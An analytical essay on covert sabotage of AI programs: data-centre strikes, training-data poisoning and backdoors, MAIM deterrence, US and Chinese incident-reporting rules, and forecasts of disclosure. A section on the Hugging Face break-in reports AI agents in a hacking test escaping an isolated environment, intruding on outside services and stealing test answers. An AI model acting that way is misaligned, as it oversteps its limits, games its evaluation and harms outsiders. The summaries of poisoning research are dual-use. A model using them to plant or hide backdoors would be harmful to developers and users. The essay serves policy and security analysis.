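Iran could keep photographers out of the underground halls at Natanz, but advanced AI companies do much of their work in enormous buildings clearly visible in satellite images. To make a new model, a developer runs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This training run adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. The weights are stored in a file that a thief could copy.

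A saboteur could attack the data centres, their power and cooling, the chips and their suppliers, the code and training data, the weights, or the staff. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that the biggest data centres are too large and give off too much heat to fit easily underground. Mint's *Why are data centres modern wartime targets?* explains that damage to power or cooling can shut a site down while leaving its servers intact. Changes to training data, by contrast, cause no physical damage that could be photographed.

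The table gives rough estimates of how much a target could hide.

| Attack | Who outside would notice | How soon | What the target could still hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone or missile strike on a data centre | Neighbours, customers, anyone with satellite images | Minutes to days | Much of the damage inside; perhaps the cause and attacker for a day or two |
| Sabotage of power or cooling | Customers, if the site serves any | Minutes to hours | Cause, attacker and most of the damage |
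| Tampering with chips | Perhaps the manufacturer or other buyers | Months, if ever | Event, cause, attacker and damage, unless another buyer finds the fault |
| Tampering with code or training data | Probably nobody until people use the model | Months, if ever | Event, cause, attacker and damage |
| Theft or corruption of weights | Nobody, unless a thief uses or publishes them | Days to years, if ever | Event, cause, attacker and damage |
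| Killing of a researcher | Family, colleagues and the press | Hours | Perhaps the attacker, and the harm to the program |
| Recruitment of an employee | Nobody before an arrest or trial | Months or years, if ever | Event, cause, attacker and damage |

### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the American and Israeli campaign against Iran began, Iranian drones hit data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power. AWS first said that "objects" had struck a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and caused "sparks and fire". 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported that around 60 services were down and that the company had not confirmed an Iranian attack was the cause.

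Late the next day, AWS told customers that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the Emirates and that a strike close to a third, in Bahrain, had also done damage. In the notice, quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*, the company blamed the strikes on "the ongoing conflict in the Middle East". It also acknowledged structural damage and disruption to its power supply (Fortune, 2026).

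The word "objects" was accurate but left out the cause, which AWS may not have been sure of on the first day. AWS could not have kept quiet for much longer, because Iranian missiles and drones had been landing around Dubai and customers could see their services had stopped. Customers also had to decide whether to wait for repairs or move their work elsewhere. AWS told them to expect a "prolonged" recovery because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

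The company was vaguer about a second disruption in Bahrain later that month. It linked the problem to nearby drones but did not say whether they had damaged its buildings, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026).

In a third episode, the two sides disagreed about whether an attack had happened. IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026) reports that on 2 April Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai and an Amazon one in Bahrain. They had threatened 18 American companies two days earlier. Dubai's government called the reports about Oracle "fake news" (Ata and Hotilin, *Dubai denies reports of an IRGC 'attack' on an Oracle data centre*). Because the Guards had reason to invent a success and Dubai to reassure foreign investors, neither statement is strong evidence without photographs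 or reports from Oracle's customers.

The full extent of the March damage took longest to emerge. In September, AWS said it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" that customers had kept at two of the sites and nowhere else, Mint reports. Most customers had backups elsewhere.

Outsiders also learned little about what the computers had been doing. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the American military runs an unclassified version of the AI model Claude on AWS, but the military did not disclose whether the strikes had affected its operations. A government can thus hide a strike's military effect even when the building's owner is fairly open about the damage.

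### Yandex in October 2026

Russia's largest internet company, Yandex, gave different amounts of information about two strikes within about two days. After a reported drone attack at Sasovo, south-east of Moscow, its cloud business admitted an "incident" and power problems but gave no cause. Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* notes that the data centre shares its grounds with a factory that makes machine tools for the defence industry, so the factory may have been the target. Neither Ukraine's military nor the regional authorities had confirmed the strike at that point.

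When drones hit a second Yandex centre, at Kaluga, the state news agency TASS quoted the company as saying the attack had put several modules completely out of operation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. This time the drones' manufacturer publicly claimed the strike, in a statement carried by Interfax-Ukraine's *Fire Point* (2026), so Yandex would have gained little from blaming a power fault.

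Counting modules still doesn't show what Russia's AI developers lost. Mint reports that Ukraine struck three Yandex centres that month and that they housed three supercomputers with American Nvidia A100 processors, which Russia has trouble replacing because of export restrictions. It does not say whether the drones destroyed any of them. An enemy trying to slow Russian AI would care more about destroying those processors than about interrupting email for a few hours.

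Amazon and Yandex both had customers who noticed the outages. A data centre used only for training could stop working without customers noticing, and a government that owned one would have no customers to warn. Satellite images would still show a hole in the roof, but not how many chips had survived. The Amazon and Yandex cases therefore probably make attacks on AI programs look harder to hide than they would be at a secret site.

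### When a training run disappoints

A saboteur may be able to weaken a model without damaging any buildings. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who propose deterring an AI race through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), suggest that hackers could quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Like the centrifuges that Stuxnet broke, the model would seem to have failed for ordinary reasons.

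Ordinary explanations are easy to find when a model performs worse than expected. The data may be poor, the code may contain a mistake, or a method that worked on a small model may not work on a large one. The forecast can also be wrong. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities.

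The essay nonetheless argues that tampering would be fairly easy to notice, because developers track a model's performance closely during training. They could then go back to a copy saved before the damage, losing only some time. The argument is good for a sudden drop in performance. It is weaker if the tampering slightly slows the model's progress from the start, since there is no drop to notice. Going back to an old copy also won't help if the next attempt uses the same corrupted data.

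Outsiders know even less, because a developer can delay a model for commercial, legal or safety reasons and does not have to say why. Suppose that 30 per cent of ordinary training runs produce a weak model, and that successful sabotage always does. The developer delays every weak model and, for other reasons, 30 per cent of the good ones. If saboteurs succeed in sabotaging one run in 20, a developer that sees a weak model should put the chance of sabotage at about 15 per cent, while an outsider who sees only the delay should put it at about 9 per cent.

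### Looking for poisoned data

Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker slips harmful examples into a model's training data, gives some idea of how confident a developer could be after an investigation. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes poisoning that lowers a model's overall performance from backdoors, which leave normal performance intact but make the model misbehave when it meets a particular trigger. A developer may notice that a model performs poorly without finding the cause, but it may see nothing wrong with a backdoored model.

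A small number of harmful training documents can be enough to poison a model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the number needed does not grow much with the size of the model. If 500 were enough, they would be one in 2,000 documents in a training set of a million, but one in two million in a set of a billion, where they would be much harder to find. The paper examined a narrow range of backdoors and did not test whether they would survive the additional training that developers normally give a model before release. It suggests that further training on clean data may remove some of them.

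To counter data poisoning, developers can filter data before training, limit the influence of suspicious examples during training, or examine the finished model. Filtering alone is not enough, since *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poisoning can survive defences applied to the data.

*SCOUT* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Its method, which measures how strongly individual words push a model towards a particular answer, detected both conspicuous triggers and triggers that blended in with ordinary medical vocabulary. But the researchers designed the medical attacks themselves, and they studied models that had received extra training for a specific purpose. Their results do not show that the method would find triggers planted by a foreign intelligence service in the training data for a huge new model.

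Investigators will sometimes have only the finished model, perhaps because the attackers deleted the poisoned examples. *ToxScreen* (2026) considers this case. Some of the backdoored models in its tests scored unusually on measures of truthfulness, and models also became easier to trick into ignoring their safety rules. These oddities could prompt an investigation, though honest mistakes in training might produce them too.

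A developer that finds planted examples has good evidence of tampering, but not necessarily of who planted them. It can't rule out tampering just because it finds nothing, especially if it was looking for backdoors and the saboteur only wanted to make the model worse.

A state could exploit this uncertainty without attacking anything. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, suggests that China might merely claim to have put backdoors in American models, which could stop the United States from trusting them with sensitive military work. Attackers usually hide sabotage, but here the supposed attacker would publicise it, and the target would be unable to prove that it had not happened.

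### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will sabotage any rival that seems close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had superintelligence, it might be able to dominate all the others. If each government expects its rivals to sabotage such a project, it has less reason to start one.

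The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), under which nuclear states do not attack each other because they expect devastating retaliation. MAIM relies instead on rivals acting before the project succeeds. They would start with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities, and the early steps would be the easiest to hide.

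Much of the published criticism concerns whether a state could tell how close its rival was to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that counting chips and data centres is not enough, because progress also comes from better algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that needed much less computing infrastructure than rival American models. A government might miss a breakthrough like that, or it might attack without good reason after seeing a rival stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud service. The article adds that a state might spread false information to look less advanced and avoid sabotage.

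Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections, which would reduce the uncertainty. MIRI calls this circular, because a government would need the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. Hendrycks has answered part of this criticism by proposing a clearer threshold for sabotage, which is when thousands of AI systems are doing AI research without human help. He thinks this research would go on for months and that rivals could detect it.

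Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would rather rely on mutual restraint and resilience than on threats of preventive war.

The second dispute is about attribution. Wildeford and Delaney say in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence depends on knowing who launched the missiles, whereas an attacker using AI could imitate another country's methods. A commenter beneath their article objects that this describes attacks carried out by AI, while MAIM concerns attacks on AI projects, and that missile strikes on data centres are attributable. Hendrycks and Khoja go further and say MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of losing a project can deter a government regardless of who might destroy it.

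A wrecked project stays wrecked even if nobody identifies the attacker. But a government that wants to prevent further attacks needs to know whom to negotiate with and what the attacker wants it to stop. Attribution therefore matters more if the attacker wants an agreement than if it only wants delay.

Delaney estimates a 25 per cent chance that this kind of pressure from China would slow American AI development by at least six months. He gets this figure by multiplying the chances that China would fear near-total loss of power (70 per cent), that it would then attack (60 per cent) and that the United States would then back down (60 per cent). These are personal judgements, and none separately estimates the chance that anyone would recognise covert sabotage.

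### Who has to see the sabotage

An attack works as a warning only if the target recognises it as sabotage. If the target's engineers blame bad data, they will replace the data and start again. As in Vićić and colleagues' model, a secret attack cannot communicate a demand. Hendrycks and Khoja say that early attacks can "act as a message that a line has been crossed", yet those are the attacks that saboteurs would try hardest to disguise. The attacker could also send a private warning. The target would then know what to stop, but its investigators would also know that there was something to find.

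Even sabotage that both sides recognise may not stop a program. MIRI reports that in tabletop exercises, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other secretly, and both continued their programs more slowly. MIRI acknowledges that the sample is small, and players in a game do not face the real danger of war.

The attacker also needs to know whether the attack worked. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that an attacker could rely on success, since a developer can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. The attacker could not learn much from a delayed release. With the invented figures above, an attacker that had expected a 50 per cent chance of success would raise its estimate only to about 66 per cent after seeing a delay.

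A target that hides real damage may provoke a heavier attack from a rival that thinks the first one failed. The target might do better to exaggerate the damage, as MI5 did when it faked an explosion at the de Havilland factory. But an attacker with a source inside the target would know the damage was exaggerated, and an AI company that pretended its best model had failed might alarm its investors.

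*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if better security made covert sabotage infeasible, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. For people who prefer MAIM to a race, Delaney lists the option of deliberately stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see more and have less need of missiles. This would also leave the developer more exposed to ordinary thieves and spies.

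Sabotage can deter governments other than the target only if they hear about it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that a balance based on threats of sabotage would be stable only if each side had enough visibility and enough ability to carry out the threats. Two rivals might manage this through secret warnings, but a third country with its own AI program would learn nothing from an attack that both concealed. It might still expect sabotage because of older cases such as Stuxnet, but those would not show which AI projects were likely to provoke it. News of a missile strike on a data centre would reach every government within days, as it did from the Gulf, but other governments would probably learn of a corrupted training run only if the attacker boasted, the target complained, or someone leaked it.

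## Would the United States or China admit sabotage of its AI effort?

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. Executives told staff at a meeting that April but did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The *New York Times* revealed the break-in in July 2024, in an article that The Star republished as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

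Two people who knew about the incident gave the newspaper the executives' reasons. The hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners, and the executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but because they didn't call the FBI, they alone judged whether a state was involved. The American government could not have admitted the intrusion at OpenAI because nobody had told it, whereas Iran's government could decide what to say about Natanz because it owned the site.

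The secret lasted about 15 months after the staff meeting. If 400 people knew it and each had a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking it per year, as in the earlier example, it had an 8 per cent chance of lasting that long. AI researchers may be more discreet than the example assumed, or the theft may have seemed too minor to leak. One employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had warned the board after the break-in that OpenAI was doing too little to stop China from stealing its secrets. He alluded to the incident on a podcast after the company fired him in 2024. OpenAI said his concerns had not led to his departure.

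### Who in America would have to report

An American AI company that suffered sabotage now could fall under several reporting rules, but most of them inform officials and not the public.

The exception is a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule for companies with publicly traded shares. A company must decide without unreasonable delay whether a cyber incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Once it decides that an incident is material, it has four business days to publish a description of the incident and its likely effect on the business. The attorney general can postpone publication for up to 30 days if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety, then for another 30, and in extraordinary national security cases for 60 more. The government could therefore keep an incident out of a company's public filings for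 about four months, after which the SEC would have to approve any further delay.

The SEC began applying the rule in December 2023, according to RANE's *The Uncertain Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Rules*. In May 2025, banking associations asked the SEC to repeal the requirement in a *Joint Petition for Rulemaking*. One of their complaints, according to LexBlog, was that publishing an incident conflicts with reporting it confidentially to other authorities. Listed companies still had to comply in autumn 2026, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*.

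The rule would miss much AI sabotage. Developers without publicly traded shares, such as OpenAI in 2023, do not file these reports. One ruined training run might not be material to a company as large as Microsoft or Alphabet. The rule also covers only cyber incidents, so the owner of a bombed data centre would instead report a large enough loss under ordinary financial reporting rules.

Congress passed a broader law in 2022, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Once it applies, companies in 16 sectors, including information technology, will have to report a substantial cyber incident to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened. CISA estimated that its draft rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting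 Requirements Closer* (2026). CISA will also be able to issue subpoenas if it suspects that a company is hiding something.

None of this applies yet. CISA missed an October 2025 legal deadline for its final rule and a May 2026 target, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026), and it missed another target in September. It sent the rule to the White House on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the rule was still under review on 11 November, and National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects it to take effect in early 2027.

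Corrupted weights or training data would probably count under CIRCIA, because the draft rule covers substantial loss of information integrity. But the 72-hour reporting period starts only when the company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, so a developer with a disappointing model and a vague suspicion would not have to report it. The public would not see the reports, because the law exempts them from freedom-of-information requests and CISA would publish only anonymised summaries. Defence contractors with security clearances already report cyber incidents to the Department of War within 72 hours.

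California's SB 53, a law specifically for the most advanced AI, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority such as the police within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. Under the law's narrow definition, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a foreign agent could steal or alter the weights of the best model in America, and the developer would not have to report it as a critical safety incident unless somebody died or suffered bodily injury.

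New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses nearly the same definition, according to a summary by the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have only 72 hours to report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and those that do not report can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Status | What becomes public |
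|---|---|---|---|
| SEC incident rule | Listed companies, to investors | In force since December 2023 | The company's own report, unless the attorney general delays it |
| CIRCIA | Larger companies in 16 sectors, to CISA | Final rule under White House review on 11 November 2026 | Anonymised summaries |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models, to the Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 2026 | Anonymised yearly summary for lawmakers and the governor, from 2027 |
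| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models, to a state financial regulator | In force from 1 January 2027 | Anonymised summary for lawmakers and the governor, from 2028 |

Journalists cannot get the Californian reports through records requests, and even lawmakers may receive redacted copies (CalMatters, 2025). Each report contains only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

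SB 53 is stricter about lying than about silence. Large developers must publish a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from theft and unauthorised changes. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow it, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer could therefore lawfully say nothing about corrupted weights, but might break the law by saying its protections had worked when it knew they had failed. The officials who blamed the loss of the *Moskva* on a fire faced no comparable rule.

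### The break-in at Hugging Face

Companies sometimes disclose much more than the law demands. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, suffered an intrusion from 11 to 13 July 2026 and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that a system of AI agents had carried out the attack from start to finish. The company admitted it did not know which language model the agents used and had not finished checking whether they had taken customers' data. It had told the police, and it advised users to replace their access tokens.

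Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well its models could hack, and they had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. This was not sabotage, because nobody had sent them to do damage. But from 16 to 21 July, Hugging Face was publicly a target that did not know its attacker, and it had chosen to admit the attack without naming anyone.

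Hugging Face had a practical reason to disclose the intrusion, since its users could protect themselves only if they knew about it. A developer whose training systems had no outside users would have less need to speak. OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent for long once Hugging Face had gone public and the police knew, but it published more than it had to. A week after its first statement, it added that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other services. By then, Fortune (2026) reported, security researchers and executives were pressing OpenAI for a fuller account.

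California's law, SB 53, probably required none of this. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had been slightly less certain. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade the developer's controls, and they thought OpenAI's agents might have done so. But they doubted that any such deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, as the law requires.

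Within days of OpenAI's statement, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had escaped too, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. An admission is less embarrassing when a competitor has just made a similar one, so the first developer to reveal sabotage may make it easier for others to follow. The comparison is imperfect because the escapes harmed outsiders, who might have revealed them anyway, while outsiders are unlikely to know about a corrupted training run.

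OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security. That requirement would not help with outsiders who attack AI systems. Arnold and Llerena propose making the theft of a model reportable even if it has harmed nobody, which would fill more of this gap.

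### How Washington handled the stolen personnel files

When Chinese hackers stole personnel files from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the American government disclosed the theft within months but took years to accuse China formally. OPM discovered the theft in April 2015 and announced on 4 June that it affected about four million current and former federal employees. In July it added that the thieves had also taken background investigation records on 21.5 million people, including the forms on which applicants for security clearances list their relatives, debts and foreign contacts.

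James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the "leading suspect" that June, but the White House decided not to accuse China formally. Officials told the *Washington Post* that disclosing the evidence might expose American intelligence methods, and that stealing another government's files was spying that America did too. China said in December that the thieves were ordinary criminals and that it had arrested some of them. Attorney General William Barr publicly blamed China for the theft in February 2020, when the Justice Department announced charges over a different hack.

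OPM had been more secretive a year earlier. In March 2014 it learned that intruders were in its network, and it quietly watched them for about two months before expelling them. The public found out from the *New York Times* that July. A U.S. House committee later found that a second intruder had entered in May 2014, while the agency was still watching the first, and had gone unnoticed for almost a year. OPM had the chance to study an intruder, which Baram considers an advantage of silence, but it still missed the more damaging theft.

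The response was probably more public in 2015 than in 2014 because OPM had to warn millions of people that their data had been stolen, which it could not do in secret. Sabotage of an AI program might leave nobody to notify in this way, so the quieter response of 2014 is a better guide to what Washington would do at first.

### What each choice would gain the United States

The best argument for American silence is that an accusation would be hard to follow up. If the president said that China had corrupted a leading American model, Congress would demand a response, and the options would include retaliating against a nuclear-armed state or visibly doing nothing. The saboteurs would also learn that their attack had worked, and customers, including the armed forces, would wonder what else had been altered. Without a public accusation, the developer and the government could still clean the affected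 systems and investigate how the saboteurs got in.

One reason for the United States to disclose sabotage is to warn other American developers. They buy chips from the same few suppliers and use much of the same software, so an attack on one of them may already have reached the others. CISA's Chris Butera said when announcing a new reporting form that "one organization's detection is another's protection". Private warnings could provide much of this benefit, but they would spread the secret among several competing companies whose employees often change jobs and talk to reporters. A government that expects a leak may prefer to announce the attack first. Some officials would also want to name China, because doing so would strengthen their case for tighter export controls or more money for security.

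The US government would therefore probably start with private warnings after a hidden attack and go public only if the attack spread, the press found out or prosecutors were ready to bring charges. The developer might disclose the attack first. In 2026, Hugging Face and OpenAI each made the announcement themselves rather than leaving it to the government.

### What a Chinese developer would have to report

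China's government would probably learn of a serious attack on a private Chinese developer sooner than the US government would learn of one on an American developer. Rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, took effect on 1 November 2025. They rank cyber incidents in four grades and require network operators to report all but the mildest. An incident reaches the second-lowest grade if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes a direct loss of over 5 million yuan (about $700,000).

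An ordinary company has four hours to tell the provincial branch of the regulator. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to tell the police and the authority that supervises their sector, which must pass on the worst cases within half an hour. The report must describe the damage, the likely cause and any clues to the attacker. A fuller report is due within 30 days of dealing with the incident. The rules cover equipment faults and accidents as well as attacks, so a developer must report a costly failure even if it says it does not know the cause. But a model that merely turned out worse than its makers hoped might not look like an incident to anyone.

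These reports go to the authorities, and the rules do not require anyone to publish them. Companies face heavier penalties for concealing an incident if serious harm follows, and may be treated leniently if they took sensible precautions and reported promptly. They therefore have good reason to tell the government everything, and the government can then decide what to tell the public.

China's state secrets law makes an unauthorised announcement risky. Officials can classify information about science and technology, as they can for defence and foreign affairs. The latest revision, in force since May 2024, also requires government bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could still do harm if disclosed. A commercial chatbot is not automatically a secret, but a developer working for the army might commit a crime by describing an attack on its systems. A developer unsure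 of the limits would be wise to ask first.

### DeepSeek in January 2025

The nearest Chinese precedent is DeepSeek's disclosure of an attack that users could notice. On 27 January 2025 the company said it was limiting new registrations because of "large-scale malicious attacks" on its services. That day its free app topped Apple's American download chart, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value as investors reacted to DeepSeek's cheap models. DeepSeek did not blame anyone for the attacks.

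Within days, state media linked the attacks to the United States. *Global Times* and an account run by the state broadcaster quoted Qi An Xin, a Chinese security company, as saying that the attacks had begun in early January. The attackers first flooded the service with traffic and later also tried to guess passwords. Qi An Xin said the password attempts came from American internet addresses, which is poor evidence of an American attacker because hackers routinely work through hijacked computers in other countries. Qi An Xin itself traced some of the traffic to two networks of hijacked devices of the kind that criminals rent out. The Chinese government does not appear to have formally accused Washington.

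DeepSeek was less open about a mistake of its own. On 29 January the security company Wiz reported that it had found a DeepSeek database, containing chat histories and secret keys, that anyone on the internet could read. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz contacted the company, but does not seem to have announced the problem.

Russia and Iran often preferred to blame an accident, because an attack made them look weak. But for DeepSeek in January 2025, an attack was the more flattering explanation, because it suggested that a small Chinese company had frightened somebody, while the open database suggested carelessness. The attack also did little harm, since existing users could still log in and nobody reported damage to the models. The case is good evidence that China will publicise a minor attack on a successful AI company, but weak evidence that it would reveal a serious one.

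China has also publicly voiced suspicions that it could not prove. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip, designed for the Chinese market, contained a "back door" that would let someone track it or switch it off. Nvidia denied it. The regulator published no evidence of tampering, but the warning helped Beijing persuade Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

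### What each choice would gain China

China's best reason for silence is that an admission would show Washington that its methods were working. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules repeatedly. If saboteurs ruined a large Chinese training run, the developer might lack the spare chips to repeat it quickly, and an honest account would reveal the shortage. It could also reveal how the developer got its chips, and if some were smuggled, a complaint about tampering would help American investigators find the smugglers. Syria had a similar reason not to complain fully in 2007, when Israel bombed a reactor that Syria had not declared.

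China already accuses the NSA of spying, and disclosure would let it add sabotage to those accusations. It could present itself as the victim of a country trying to hold back its development, which might win sympathy abroad and would help sell Chinese chips at home. The Chinese regulator would not have to prove much, judging by the accusation over Wuhan's earthquake centre. China could also choose when to disclose, perhaps just after the United States had accused Chinese hackers, and could describe a break-in without mentioning the damage.

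Beijing would therefore be most likely to publicise attacks that failed or did little harm. It would probably conceal an attack that set back its leading developer, at least until that developer had recovered.

### Investors, customers and excuses

Unlike Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, an AI developer usually has shareholders, as well as customers who can leave. Customers may do so if they think someone has tampered with a model, which gives the developer a reason to conceal sabotage. But a company raising money cannot safely lie to investors about a serious loss, because American securities fraud law covers private companies as well as listed ones. The company would probably compromise by telling large investors confidentially, which means more people could leak the news.

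Competition makes it riskier to admit sabotage. Researchers who hear that their employer has lost a year's work may join a rival, and investors may follow them. The attacker may conclude that one more attack would finish the project. But a rival that does not know about the setback will keep racing even though its competitor has fallen behind. If each side would slow down when it felt safely ahead, the country with the damaged program might gain by admitting the damage, though few governments would want to rely on their rival's restraint.

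A false claim of sabotage can also be useful. A developer that has spent billions of dollars on a poor model would rather blame foreign agents than its own engineers. It could then ask the government to guard its data centres or subsidise safer chips. Nuclear officials were also tempted to blame sabotage, but unlike AI developers, they did not have to persuade private investors to pay for the next attempt.

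Suppose that 200 expensive training runs produce weak models and that sabotage caused 30 of these failures, or 15 per cent, as in the previous section's example. Suppose also that half of the victims discover the sabotage and announce it, while one in ten of the other 170 developers falsely claims sabotage. Investors would then hear 15 true claims and 17 false ones, so a claim would be slightly more likely to be false than true.

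If outside investigators rejected nine in ten of the false claims and none of the true ones, fewer than two false claims would survive, and about 90 per cent of the remaining claims would be true. Honest victims therefore have a reason to let outsiders examine the evidence. OpenAI did something similar in July 2026 when it asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its agents had behaved. But after foreign sabotage, a company would find it harder to open its training systems to outsiders, because the investigators would see its most valuable secrets and the government might classify their findings.

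### Forecasts

The percentages below are judgements and do not come from a statistical model. They assume that a foreign state caused the event and that the two countries are not openly at war. "Admits" means the developer or the government publicly says within six months that the event was a deliberate attack. "Names a state" means a government official does so on the record in the same period.

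| Event | US admits | US names a state | China admits | China names a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible strike on a large data centre | 98% | 85% | 90% | 75% |
| Confirmed intrusion that damaged a model or its training systems | 50% | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| Suspected tampering that investigators cannot prove | 10% | 3% | 10% | 8% |

Either government would find it hard to deny a drone strike that neighbours had filmed. China is less likely than the United States to admit one because it can remove videos from its internet and call a fire an industrial accident, at least for a while. Neither government is likely to be frank about the damage. There is perhaps a 10 per cent chance that either would publish the number of AI chips it had lost, although a publicly listed American owner might reveal the approximate cost in its accounts.

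The figures for a confirmed intrusion are the least certain, because they depend heavily on who owns the damaged system. The chance of an American admission might be 75 per cent if the developer was a listed company and the damage was material, but only 15 per cent if the model belonged to a classified military project. In many of the cases where the United States admitted an attack, a journalist would probably have found out first. China would rarely admit an intrusion without blaming somebody, since making the accusation would usually be its reason for going public.

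A developer that only suspected tampering would often be honest in staying silent, because it would not know whether anyone had attacked it. American lawyers would also advise against an accusation it could not support. Chinese officials have shown less concern about proof, so they would be more likely to name a state, especially if they suspected American chips rather than a Chinese company's training data.

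Some of these estimates could soon change. If California made tampering with model weights reportable even when nobody was hurt, more officials would know about attacks on American models, and the chance of a public admission might rise by a few percentage points. The final CIRCIA rule would have a similar effect if it clearly covered AI developers. Stock market listings by private developers would raise the chance more, because reports filed with the SEC are public. A government takeover of the leading projects would sharply lower the American figures.

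The best evidence would be past cases that have not yet come to light. If reporters found that an American developer and the government had together hidden sabotage for two or three years, the 50 per cent estimate for a confirmed intrusion would be too high. The 25 per cent estimate for China would be too low if CVERC or the Ministry of State Security published a detailed account of an attack that had ruined an important training run. An accusation that mentioned only stolen data or a brief interruption of service would not justify changing the estimate for China.
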